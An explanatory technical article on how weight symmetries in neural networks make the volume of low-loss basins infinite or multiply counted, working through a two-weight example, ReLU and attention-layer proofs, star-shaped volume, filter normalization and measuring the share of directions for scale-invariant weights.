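# How weight symmetries make the volume of neural network minima infinite or multiply counted, and what can be measured instead

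## What is basin volume, and what is a weight symmetry?

The basin volume of a trained neural network is the size of the region of weight space, around the trained weights, where the network still fits its training data well. Researchers have used basin volume to explain why neural networks predict well on data they were not trained on. A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Weight symmetries complicate the use of basin volume because they affect how much of weight space a function occupies without affecting the function.

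A neural network turns an input x, such as an image coded as a list of numbers, into an output through a series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The multipliers are its weights, and the constants it adds (the biases) count as weights too. For a network of fixed design with N weights, the weight vector θ lists their values. It is a point in an N-dimensional weight space, and each point determines a function f(θ, x). Several points may determine the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call two such points observationally equivalent.

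The training loss L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, lowers the loss by making small changes to the weights, each chosen to reduce the loss on a few examples. A minimum is a weight vector from which no small change lowers the loss. A network generalizes if it also does well on examples outside the training set.

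The low-loss region is the set of all weight vectors whose training loss is below a chosen threshold. The choice is a convention. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) used 0.1 for most tasks and 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where typical losses are much smaller. The region may have several disconnected pieces. The piece around a minimum contains every point that can be reached from the minimum by a path, straight or curved, that stays inside the region. Its volume is a length if there is one weight and an area if there are two. In N dimensions, the volume of a box is the product of its N edge lengths. Mathematicians call this ordinary volume Lebesgue measure. Regions can also be measured in other ways, such as by the probability that randomly drawn weights land in them.

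The term "basin" is less precise than these definitions. Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, defined a basin as the points in a neighbourhood of the minimum with loss below a cutoff. They measured it by following random straight lines out from the minimum and recording how far each ran before the loss passed the cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, noted that this definition leaves "neighbourhood" undefined and that the procedure finds the star-shaped volume, which is the volume of the part of the basin that straight lines from the minimum reach without leaving the basin. A winding basin can extend well beyond this part.

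### Why volume came to matter

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, proposed that training should look for a flat minimum, a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. At a sharp minimum, the weights need high precision because a small error in one of them spoils the fit. To make the region's size computable, they put a box around the weight vector, with edges parallel to the weight axes. Each edge has length 2Δw, where Δw is the amount that weight may vary while the outputs stay within a set tolerance. With N weights, the box has volume 2^N times the product of all the Δw.

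They interpret the negative logarithm of that volume as a message length. Suppose a sender wants to transmit one weight to a receiver who knows only the interval of possible values. The sender halves the interval, writes one bit to identify the half that contains the weight, and repeats this until the remaining interval fits inside the tolerated range. Each halving of the tolerance adds one bit. Summed over all the weights, the message length is minus the base-2 logarithm of the box volume, up to a constant that is the same for every box. The minimum description length principle connects this length to generalization. Among models that account for the data, it favors the one for which the model and its remaining errors together take the fewest bits to describe.

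Scherlis and Belrose give a version of the argument without the box. In their version, the receiver knows the distribution that the initial weights came from. If that distribution is uniform over a bounded set S, specifying a region A inside S takes a message of length log vol(S) − log vol(A). A region that fills a thousandth of S takes about ten bits, and one that fills a millionth takes about twenty. The sender needs to specify only the region, not an exact point in it, because all the networks in the region perform about equally well.

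Description length makes a large region desirable, but it does not explain why ordinary training, which contains no term for volume, should end up in one. Huang and colleagues offered a geometric explanation. They built bad minima by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra examples. On a dataset of house-number photographs, a network trained normally reached 97.1% accuracy on test images and one trained with the extra term reached 28.2%, though both classified every training image correctly. They estimated that the basins around the good minima were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude, so a search that lands at random in a low-loss region would practically never hit a bad minimum.

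Such numbers come from the dimension N, the number of parameters. Fan and colleagues point out that a minimum twice as flat along every parameter has 2^N times the volume. For a small network with a thousand weights, that factor is about 10^301.

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) presents the idea as the volume hypothesis, according to which training finds solutions that generalize because those solutions occupy more of weight space. On this account, generalization comes mostly from the network's design, which gives good functions more volume, and depends less on the specifics of SGD. One of the paper's tests was a guess-and-check search, which draws weight vectors at random until one classifies the whole training set correctly. The search is practical only with small training sets, where it reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

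Authors differ over which volume the hypothesis concerns. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) ask how much of the set of all weight vectors with zero training error generalizes well. They contrast this with the definition used by Scherlis and Belrose and by Fan and colleagues, which concerns the size of individual low-loss basins. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions, because many small basins may have a greater total volume than a single large basin.

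### Symmetries, groups and orbits

Both versions compare amounts of weight space, so it matters how many weight vectors stand for one function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the transformations of the weights that make no difference to a network, and they distinguish them by what stays the same. The strictest kind preserves the output on every possible input. If g is the transformation and g·θ the weight vector it produces from θ, then

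f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all θ and all x.

In this report, "weight symmetry" always means this strict kind. A looser kind preserves only the loss on particular data. Scherlis and Belrose found an example in a set of digit images where several pixels were never lit. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the loss on that set, but changing them would affect the network's output on an image with one of those pixels lit, so the change is not a weight symmetry.

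Weight symmetries form groups. A group is a set of transformations that includes the one that changes nothing, the inverse of every member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The orbit of a weight vector is the set of all points that can be reached from it by transformations in the group. Two orbits are either identical or share no points, so the orbits partition weight space. The network's function is the same at every point of an orbit, so the loss is too. A low-loss region that contains one point of an orbit therefore contains the whole orbit, however far it extends.

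That distance depends on whether the symmetry is continuous or discrete. The standard continuous example uses a ReLU neuron, which outputs its summed input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying z by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. One can therefore multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by that number without changing the network's function. This is a rescaling symmetry. Its factor can vary smoothly over all positive values, so the orbit is a curve (or a higher-dimensional surface, if several neurons each have their own factor).

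A discrete symmetry moves a weight vector in a jump rather than continuously. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives another weight vector for the same function. This is called a permutation symmetry. If a neuron uses the S-shaped function tanh, flipping the sign of all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the network's function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Under these symmetries, the orbit of a weight vector is a finite set of separate points.

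### A network with two weights

Both kinds of symmetry appear in a network small enough to draw. Let

f(x) = w2·w1·x,

with one input, one hidden neuron, one output, no biases and no nonlinear step. Its weight space is a plane, with w1 measured across and w2 upwards. The network multiplies its input by the product w1·w2, and nothing else about the two weights affects the function. Give it a single training example, x = 1 with desired output y = 1, and use the squared error as the loss:

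L(w1, w2) = (w1·w2 − 1)².

The loss is zero on the hyperbola w1·w2 = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) starts with the same network and half this loss for its picture of deeper linear networks.

Now set the threshold at 0.01. The loss lies below it when w1·w2 differs from 1 by less than s = 0.1, the square root of the threshold. So the low-loss region is a band around the hyperbola, bounded by the curves w1·w2 = 0.9 and w1·w2 = 1.1. Some cuts through its positive branch show the shape:

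| w1 | w2 at zero loss | w2 with loss below 0.01 | height of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 to 11 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.009 to 0.011 | 0.002 |

The band extends indefinitely to the right, getting thinner and closer to the horizontal axis. It does the same upwards along the vertical axis. The negative branch is the same shape rotated 180 degrees about the origin.

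The symmetries explain this picture. For any nonzero number a, replacing w1 with a·w1 and w2 with w2/a leaves the product unchanged. When a is positive, this moves a point along its branch, which is the point's rescaling orbit. Setting a = −1 flips both signs and maps each branch onto the other. No path within the region connects the two branches, because it would have to cross an axis, where the product is zero and the loss is 1. The connected part of the region around the minimum (1, 1) is therefore only the positive branch.

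A network can have one of these symmetries without the other. Putting a ReLU between the two weights preserves the rescaling symmetry but breaks the flip symmetry. At x = 1, the weights (−1, −1) now produce 0 instead of 1, so the negative branch is no longer part of the low-loss region. Using tanh instead of ReLU preserves the flip symmetry but breaks the rescaling symmetry.

Straight lines from a point in this band reach only a small part of it. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and lie on the same branch, but halfway between them, at (5.5, 0.55), the product is about 3.0 and the loss about 4.1. A straight line from (1, 1) can stay inside the band only until about w1 = 2 in one direction or w2 = 2 in the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) reports the same effect in a five-layer network with its last two layers rescaled by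 m and 1/m. As m grew, the loss at the midpoint between the original and rescaled weights increased without limit.

The point on a branch where training ends depends on the starting weights. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that, for this network, w1² − w2² stays constant under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1) and training from (2, 0.1) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), but both trained networks compute the same function.

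The message-length reading works well enough near one of these minima. At (1, 1), each weight can move independently by about 0.049 in either direction before the loss can reach 0.01. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count, up to its constant, is then about 8.7 bits for the pair. But their box covers only a small piece of an endless band, and the band's thinning alone does not guarantee a finite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the connected low-loss region around a minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. An infinite volume does not give a finite number of bits, and if every minimum has infinite volume, volume cannot rank them.

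The other difficulty is that the same function can appear in more than one place in weight space. The weights (−1, −1) compute the same function as (1, 1) and have an equally large band around them, which a measurement taken around (1, 1) leaves out. Measuring how much of weight space belongs to the function f(x) = x requires counting both branches, while measuring one basin requires counting only one. The two counts differ by a factor of two, or one bit. In a wide network, permutations alone produce far more copies.

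## Why does a ReLU network's low-loss region have infinite volume?

The band around the hyperbola w1·w2 = 1 never ends, but it keeps getting thinner, so its area might still be finite. An integral settles the matter. At a given w1, the positive branch has height 2s/w1, with s = 0.1 as before, and the piece between w1 = a and w1 = b has area

∫ (2s/w1) dw1 = 2s·ln(b/a).

The area depends only on the ratio b/a. The piece from 1 to 10 has an area of about 0.46. The piece from 10 to 100 has the same area, because it is ten times as long and ten times as thin. The band contains infinitely many such pieces, so its area is infinite.

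The area grows slowly, though. If neither weight may exceed R, then w1 runs from about 1/R (where w2 reaches R) up to R, and the area is about 4s·ln R:

| largest weight allowed, R | area of the positive branch |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 2.76 |

Even at R = 10^100, the area is only about 92. In larger networks the growth is usually far faster.

### The proof for one hidden layer

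The theorem of Dinh and colleagues extends this result to any network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no biases. Let θ1 be the n1 weights into the hidden layer and θ2 the n2 weights out of it, and let θ = (θ1, θ2) be a minimum. Each layer must have at least one nonzero weight, because otherwise the output would be constant. The threshold can be any value above the loss at θ.

The proof begins with a small box centred on θ that lies entirely inside the low-loss region. Such a box exists because the loss is continuous, so small enough changes to the weights don't push the loss over the threshold. Each weight in the box varies by less than r in either direction, so the box has volume v = (2r)^(n1+n2). If r is small enough, the box also contains no points where θ1 is zero.

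The rescaling symmetry then moves the box. For any α > 0, let

Tα(θ1, θ2) = (α·θ1, θ2/α).

This rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, so every point of the moved box has the same loss as the point it came from. As α varies continuously from 1, the box moves continuously through weight space, so all its images lie in the same connected part of the low-loss region as θ.

Tα multiplies n1 of the box's side lengths by α and divides the other n2 by α, so the image has volume v·α^(n1−n2).

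When the layers have different numbers of weights, this factor is enough to make the region's volume infinite. The volume of the image grows without limit as α increases if n1 is larger than n2, and as α shrinks towards zero if n1 is smaller. In both cases, the region contains boxes of arbitrarily large volume.

When n1 = n2, every image has the same volume v, and the proof needs infinitely many images that do not overlap. Let M be the absolute value of the largest weight in θ1. Anywhere in the original box, the largest incoming weight has an absolute value between M − r and M + r. Now choose

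α = 2(M + r)/(M − r).

After one application of Tα, the largest incoming weight is at least α(M − r) = 2(M + r), which is larger than any incoming weight in the original box, so the two boxes don't overlap. A second application gives a third box beyond the second, and this can be repeated indefinitely. The volume of the region is therefore at least v + v + v + …, which is infinite.

The two-weight network has n1 = n2 = 1, so the equal case applies. A box with r = 0.04 around (1, 1) fits inside the band, and the recipe gives α ≈ 2.17. The first three boxes cover w1 from 0.96 to 1.04, from 2.08 to 2.25 and from 4.51 to 4.88. Each has an area of 0.0064.

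The volume is still infinite when the network has biases. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged if each hidden neuron's bias is scaled along with its incoming weights and the output bias stays as it is. The same argument applies to deeper networks, because any hidden layer and the two sets of weights next to it form a smaller network of the same kind.

By Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, every minimum of a ReLU network is therefore infinitely flat, whether it generalizes well or badly.

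Limiting the weights to a maximum size R makes the volumes finite, but how two networks compare then depends on R. Suppose a second copy of the two-weight network has to output 100 instead of 1 at x = 1, with the same tolerance s. The area of its positive branch is about 4s·ln R − 2s·ln 100. The first network's area is 2 times the second's at R = 100, 1.5 times at R = 1,000, and 1.2 times at R = 1,000,000, and the ratio tends to 1 as R grows.

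### The same problem in attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain another continuous symmetry. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of d numbers. An attention head turns one token's vector x into a query x·WQ and another token's vector y into a key y·WK, each with k numbers. The dot product of the query and key, divided by a constant, gives a score for how much the first token draws on the second. The softmax function turns the scores for all the tokens into positive shares that add up to 1.

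The score depends on the two weight matrices only through the product WQ·WKᵀ. Zhao and colleagues describe the symmetry that results. For any invertible k-by-k matrix g, replace

WQ with WQ·g⁻¹ and WK with WK·gᵀ.

The query-key product becomes WQ·g⁻¹·g·WKᵀ, and g cancels. A rescaling symmetry gives each ReLU neuron one free number. This symmetry gives an attention head with k = 64 4,096 free numbers, the entries of the 64 × 64 matrix g.

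The change in volume also cancels. The query matrix has d rows, and multiplying each by g⁻¹ changes volume by a factor of |det g|^(−d), where det g is the determinant of g. The key matrix contributes |det g|^d, so the overall factor is 1. The orbit still extends to infinity, because we can multiply all the query weights by any positive α and divide all the key weights by α. The low-loss region therefore has infinite volume, by the same chain of equal-volume, non-overlapping boxes as in the ReLU proof.

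A head also has value weights, which determine what information it passes on, and output weights, which feed that information into the rest of the network. Zhao and colleagues note that an invertible matrix can be inserted between these two as well. If the number of rows on one side equals the number of columns on the other, the volume factor is again 1.

Biases and position encodings change the details of this symmetry. If the queries and keys have biases, the symmetry survives, but g must act on the biases as well as the weights to preserve the function. In basic attention, the key bias can also take any value without changing the function, because it adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

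Rotary position encodings, which many language models use to record word order, restrict the symmetry much more. They divide the k coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation between WQ and WKᵀ that depends on the distance between the tokens, and g can cancel only if it commutes with that rotation at every distance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives that each coordinate pair can still have its own rotation and scale factor. That leaves k free numbers instead of k², or 128 instead of 16,384 for a head with k = 128.

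*GaugeQuant* (2026) considers only rotations, because it uses the symmetry to make weights easier to store at low precision, and it finds too few of them left between query and key to help. The volume is still infinite, because the scale factors can make the weights arbitrarily large, while rotations keep their overall size the same. Rotary encodings also leave the matrix between value and output weights unrestricted, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), which characterizes the full symmetry group of multi-head attention with these encodings.

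The volume factor of 1 depends on having as many query heads as key heads. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. *GaugeQuant* notes that all the heads in such a group must share the same rotation between value and output weights. Scaling is constrained in the same way. If q query heads share a key head, dividing the key weights by α requires multiplying all q sets of query weights by α, so the changes in volume no longer cancel and the volume factor becomes α^(d·k·(q−1)). With d = 4,096, k = 128 and q = 4, doubling the query weights and halving the key weights multiplies volume by about 10^473,000 without changing the function.

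### An unbounded region can have finite volume

A region can extend to infinity and still have finite volume, so the step about boxes is necessary to show that the volume is infinite. If the band's height were 2s/w1² instead of 2s/w1, the part to the right of w1 = 1 would still extend to infinity, but its area would be 2s, or 0.2.

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that a wide network's low-loss region is connected and unbounded at every threshold the loss can reach, if the network meets the following conditions. The first hidden layer must have at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples, and later layers must get steadily narrower. The loss must be a convex function of the outputs. The activation function must be piecewise linear but not a single straight line, must always rise or always fall, and must cover all real values. Leaky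 ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, qualifies, but ordinary ReLU does not because it is flat there. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced the width requirement to one neuron more than the number of examples.

Nguyen observes that for leaky ReLU, rescaling alone makes the region unbounded. The theorem also covers activation functions without that symmetry, using the spare neurons in a wide layer. When a layer has more neurons than there are training examples, some neuron's outputs on those examples are a weighted sum of the other neurons' outputs. Its outgoing weights can therefore be reduced to zero, with the other neurons' outgoing weights adjusted to compensate, without changing the training loss. Its incoming weights can then be made arbitrarily large.

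The theorem proves nothing about volume. A spare neuron's outgoing weights might need to stay closer and closer to zero as its incoming weights grow, and the region could thin out quickly in that direction. (For leaky ReLU, the box argument fills the gap.)

In a network this wide, all minima with loss below the threshold lie in the same connected region, whether they generalize well or badly. The connected region around each minimum is therefore the same set, so comparing the minima by the volume of that region would be pointless even if the volume were finite.

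### Infinite volume without symmetry

If the small network uses tanh instead of ReLU, so that f(x) = w2·tanh(w1·x), the rescaling symmetry disappears and each orbit has only two points, but the area is still infinite. For large w1, tanh(w1) is close to 1, so any w2 between about 0.9 and 1.1 keeps the loss at x = 1 below 0.01. The low-loss region becomes a strip of constant height 0.2 that extends to infinity, and its area grows in proportion to R instead of ln R.

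Unlike the points on the hyperbola, the points along this strip correspond to different functions. For x = 0.1, the network outputs about 0.13 at w1 = 1 and w2 = 1.31, but almost exactly 1 at w1 = 100 and w2 = 1. Both settings fit the training example. Counting each orbit only once would still leave this area infinite, since the strip contains infinitely many orbits.

Inputs that are zero in every training example, such as the never-lit pixels in Scherlis and Belrose's digit images, have a similar effect. The weights on them are free, meaning that changing them doesn't affect the training loss, so the low-loss region extends along those weights in both directions without getting thinner. Fan and colleagues suggest that free weights may be common, since large networks may learn to rely on only some of their weights. A ReLU neuron's outgoing weights are also free if its summed input is negative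 for every training example, because its output is then always zero on the training data. Those weights could still matter for a new input that activates the neuron.

Some ReLU neurons output zero on every input. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a neuron with one input that computes ReLU(a·x + b). The settings (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) both give zero everywhere, yet no rescaling or reordering turns one into the other. So the standard symmetries do not account for all the redundancy in ReLU weights.

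The most common cause in classification is the loss itself. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Softmax computes this probability from the network's output scores, and it depends on how far the correct class's score is above or below the others. In a ReLU network with D layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every score by c^D. If the correct class already has the highest score on every training example, any c above 1 widens its lead on each example and lowers the loss, which approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it.

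The low-loss region has infinite volume because it contains arbitrarily large balls. In some small ball around the trained weights, the network classifies all the training examples correctly and the loss is below the threshold. For any c > 1, multiplying every point in that ball by c gives a ball with c^N times the volume, where N is the number of weights, and the loss there is even lower. Biases make little difference, because in any network whose last layer is linear, scaling up that layer alone, including its biases, widens the correct classes' leads in the same way.

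In the two-weight network, let w1·w2 be the score for "yes" against a fixed score of 0 for "no", and let "yes" be the correct answer at x = 1. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−w1·w2)), which is below 0.1 whenever w1·w2 exceeds about 2.25. The low-loss region is now everything beyond a hyperbola instead of a thin band along one. It fills 89% of the square where both weights are between 0 and 10, and 99.8% of the square where both are between 0 and 100.

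### Counting only what straight lines reach

Experiments with basin volume report finite numbers because they estimate only the star-shaped volume. If r is the distance that a straight line from the minimum runs before the loss passes the threshold, the star-shaped volume for a network with N weights is

V = (volume of the unit ball in N dimensions) × (average of r^N over all directions).

With N in the thousands or more, the longest line dominates the average, so the estimate tends to rise with the number of directions. Fan and colleagues used 500 directions per minimum and compared only minima of the same network design.

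They accept that the true volume is often infinite but defend the local measure. Test loss can vary widely across a connected low-loss region, so the part near a minimum may be more informative about that minimum than the whole region. They also argue that errors in the estimate matter little if the differences between minima are much larger, as they appeared to be in their experiments.

They then ask whether rescaling changes the star-shaped volume, and they work out the answer for the two-weight network. From a minimum (b, 1/b), a straight line through the band can leave it across either edge. The upper edge curves in towards the minimum and blocks the view of what lies behind it, much as a bend in a corridor does. The lines that just touch the upper edge mark where the view narrows. From (1, 1), with s = 0.1, the contact points are at w1 = 0.77 and 1.43. Beyond them, the visible part of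 the band tapers to a point at w1 = 0.44 on one side and 2.04 on the other. Integrating over the visible part gives

V = 2√(2s(1+s)) + 2s·ln[(1+p)/(1−p)] − (1−s)·ln[(1+q)/(1−q)],

where p = √(s/(1+s)) and q = √(2s/(1+s)). For s = 0.1, the area is about 0.24. The formula does not contain b, so the star-shaped area is the same at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at every other minimum on the branch.

Measures based on curvature fail this test. At (1, 1), the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction is 4, while at (10, 0.1) it is about 200. Fan and colleagues say the comparison suggests that star-shaped volume may be more robust than other flatness measures, but that it is unclear whether the result holds in higher dimensions.

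In general it does not hold, and the reason is already in the ReLU proof. Rescaling is a linear map, so it takes straight lines to straight lines. It also maps the low-loss region onto itself. The part of the region that straight lines reach from θ therefore becomes exactly the part that they reach from Tα(θ), and its volume changes by the same factor as any other volume:

V(Tα(θ)) = α^(n1−n2)·V(θ).

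The factor is 1 in the two-weight network because it has one weight on each side, but networks don't generally have this balance. Fan and colleagues also use a toy network with three incoming weights and one outgoing weight, where the factor is α². Making the incoming weights ten times larger therefore increases the star-shaped volume a hundredfold.

In a classifier for 784-pixel images with one hidden layer and ten outputs, each hidden neuron has 785 incoming parameters (784 weights and a bias) and 10 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming parameters and halving the outgoing weights of a single neuron multiplies the star-shaped volume by 2^775, or about 10^233. Fan and colleagues trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. Doubling that network's whole first layer and halving the weights after it would change the star-shaped volume by about 50,600 orders of magnitude.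 In a different network, Huang and colleagues estimated that the volumes of good and bad minima differ by 10,000 orders of magnitude or more. The raw star-shaped volume can therefore differ more between two settings of the weights that compute the same function than between a function that generalizes and one that does not.

The star-shaped volume can also be infinite. In the two-weight classifier with cross-entropy, the region beyond the hyperbola is convex, so straight lines from any of its points reach all of its infinite area. In larger bias-free ReLU networks that classify all their training data correctly, the lines that head almost directly away from the origin never leave the low-loss region, and they form a cone of infinite volume. An experiment can still return a finite estimate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction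 away from the origin, so a sample of 500 lines will almost never include one from the cone. Fan and colleagues also stop each line after a fixed distance, which keeps their estimate finite.

### What filter normalization corrects

The usual protection against rescaling is filter normalization, which measures distances relative to the size of the weights. Fan and colleagues draw a random number for each weight and multiply it by the norm of the weight's layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In a convolutional network, they use the norm of the weight's filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies across an image. If they multiplied by the size of each weight instead, a weight of zero would never move, and the procedure would treat it as completely unconstrained.

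This works when rescaling changes a whole layer. If rescaling doubles the weights in one layer and halves those in the next, the random steps also double in the first and halve in the second. Each line then passes through the same functions as before, so the measured volume stays the same (ignoring biases).

Each ReLU neuron can have its own scale factor. In an ordinary ReLU layer, one can scale a single filter and preserve the network's output by dividing only the next-layer weights applied to that filter's output. Fan and colleagues' claim that all the filters in a convolutional layer must change together is therefore stricter than necessary.

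How badly this upsets the measurement depends on which weights share a norm. Take the classifier with 784 pixels, 256 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Assume that all the hidden neurons start with equal norms, both for their incoming numbers and for their outgoing weights, and that each output draws equally on all of them. Now double the incoming numbers of one neuron and halve its outgoing weights. The volume formula gives the following changes:

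| size of the random steps | change in measured star-shaped volume |
|---|---|
| the same for all weights | multiplied by about 10^233 |
| proportional to the norm of the whole layer | divided by about 10^273 |
| proportional to the norm of each neuron's incoming numbers | divided by about 24 |

Using one norm for the whole layer overcorrects. Doubling one neuron out of 256 raises the layer's norm by only 0.6%, but that increase applies to each of about 200,000 incoming parameters, and the factors multiply. Using a separate norm for each neuron removes nearly all of the error. Some remains because a neuron's outgoing weights belong to the neurons in the next layer, whose norms hardly change when one of their 256 incoming weights does.

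Rescaling can also change curvature measures that were designed to correct for it. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) discusses several supposedly scale-invariant measures that multiply each layer's curvature by the layer's squared norm. Rescaling whole layers leaves these measures unchanged, but rescaling individual neurons still changes them.

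These calculations show what rescaling can do to a measurement, but ordinary training may not produce such extreme cases. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a network and then continued training it, its flatness quickly returned to a more typical value. When Fan and colleagues repeated their digit experiments without filter normalization, the minima kept the same qualitative pattern, with more variation between runs. The longest line still shrank as a power of the number of training examples, but the exponent went from −0.18 with normalization to −0.09 without it. So for networks that share a design and a training method, the ranking of their volumes seems more trustworthy than the volumes themselves. Even the ranking becomes doubtful if the networks started from weights of different sizes or were trained by different methods, because they may then sit at different points on their orbits.

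## What do normalization layers change, and what can be measured on a sphere?

A ReLU neuron's incoming weights can grow without changing the function only if its outgoing weights shrink to match. Normalization layers, which most large networks contain, remove that condition. A normalization layer shifts and rescales the numbers passing through it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Batch normalization computes the mean and standard deviation for each neuron over a batch of training examples, while layer normalization computes them for each example over all the neurons in a layer.

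Suppose a neuron's summed input is z = w·x, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch. Multiplying the weights w by a positive number c multiplies z, μ and σ by c too, so the normalized value stays the same:

(c·z − c·μ) / (c·σ)

= (z − μ) / σ.

This property is called scale invariance. Under batch normalization, each neuron (or each filter, in a convolutional network) has its own factor c. Layer normalization allows only one factor for the whole layer, because it computes the mean and standard deviation over all the neurons together, as van Laarhoven (2017) notes in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. Group normalization has one factor for each group of filters, according to *Spherical Perspective on Learning with Normalization Layers* (2020).

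In practice the invariance is approximate. Implementations divide by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the weights by c has the same effect as replacing ε with ε/c². *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) explains that the invariance holds when ε is small enough to ignore. The approximation gets worse as the weights shrink. If σ starts at 1 and ε is 0.00001, multiplying the weights by 0.001 reduces the normalized value to about 30% of its original value. A trained network with batch normalization also uses stored values of μ and σ on new inputs, and these must be rescaled along with the weights to keep the output the same.

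After normalizing, the layer multiplies each value by a learned gain γ and adds a learned shift β. Neither is scale-invariant, as *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) points out. If a ReLU comes next, the gain and shift restore the rescaling symmetry, because multiplying a neuron's gain and shift by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged.

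The two-weight network shows the difference. Weight normalization, a related method, divides a neuron's weights by their own norm. Applied to w1, it gives

f(x) = w2·(w1/|w1|)·x.

Now w1 affects the output only through its sign, and w2 acts as the gain. For positive w1, the loss at x = 1 is below 0.01 whenever w2 is between 0.9 and 1.1. This low-loss region is a strip of constant height, as it was with tanh, instead of a thinning band around the hyperbola, so its area again grows in proportion to R.

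### The low-loss region is a cone

A single weight has only two directions, so a neuron with two incoming weights, a and b, shows the geometry better. Apply weight normalization to it and give it one training example, with inputs 1 and 0 and desired output 0. Its output is a/√(a² + b²), and the squared error is

L(a, b) = a²/(a² + b²).

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) use this same loss as a toy example in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*. The loss depends only on the direction of (a, b). It is below 0.01 when that direction is within 5.7 degrees of straight up or straight down, so the low-loss region is a pair of wedges that meet at the origin.

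With n scale-invariant weights, a low-loss region that contains w contains every point c·w on the ray from the origin through w. A set with this property is a cone, whatever the shape of its cross-section. The cone fills the same share p of every ball centred on the origin. If V is the volume of the unit ball, the cone's volume within radius R is therefore

p·V·R^n.

Doubling R multiplies this volume by 2^n, so the total volume is infinite, as it is for ReLU networks. But a ReLU rescaling multiplies volume by α^(n1−n2), which equals 1 when n1 = n2, while multiplying n scale-invariant weights by c > 1 always increases it, by a factor of c^n.

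The curvature also behaves differently. Differentiating L(c·w) = L(w) once and then again with respect to w gives

∇L(c·w) = ∇L(w)/c and ∇²L(c·w) = ∇²L(w)/c².

Gradients therefore shrink in proportion to 1/norm, and curvature in proportion to 1/norm². In the toy example, the curvature across the upper wedge is 2 at (0, 1) and 0.02 at (0, 10). Moving outwards along the hyperbola raised the largest curvature instead, because one weight grew while the other shrank. Scale-invariant weights have no such trade-off, so multiplying them all by a large enough number makes any minimum look as flat as desired.

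The star-shaped volume is also infinite, because straight lines that start at w and point in nearly the same direction as w never leave the cone.

### The share of directions

The share p is finite and does not depend on R, so it can replace volume as a measure. It is the fraction of directions that lie in the low-loss region, or equivalently the fraction of the unit sphere's surface inside the cone. It is also the probability of drawing a low-loss weight vector from an isotropic Gaussian, which draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. This probability is p at every variance because every direction is equally likely and changing the variance changes only how long the weight vectors tend to be.

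In the toy example, the two wedges cover 6.4% of all directions. Specifying them takes −log2(0.064), or about 4 bits. This length is finite, so the description-length argument works again.

Small differences in angle become enormous differences in share when there are many weights. Consider a round cone that contains all directions within an angle φ of its axis. The directions at angle t from the axis form a sphere of radius sin t with one dimension fewer, so their number is proportional to sin^(n−2)(t), and

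p = ∫₀^φ sin^(n−2)(t) dt / ∫₀^π sin^(n−2)(t) dt.

For half-angles φ of 30 and 60 degrees, this gives:

| weights, n | share at 30° | share at 60° | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 33% | 2 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 25% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 7 × 10^−32 | 5 × 10^−8 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^−303 | 9.9 × 10^−65 | 3.6 × 10^238 |

With 1,000 weights, the narrow cone takes about 1,005 bits to specify and the wide one about 213. Nearly all directions in such a space are almost perpendicular to any given axis, so both cones contain a tiny fraction of all directions, and most of the directions in each cone lie close to its edge.

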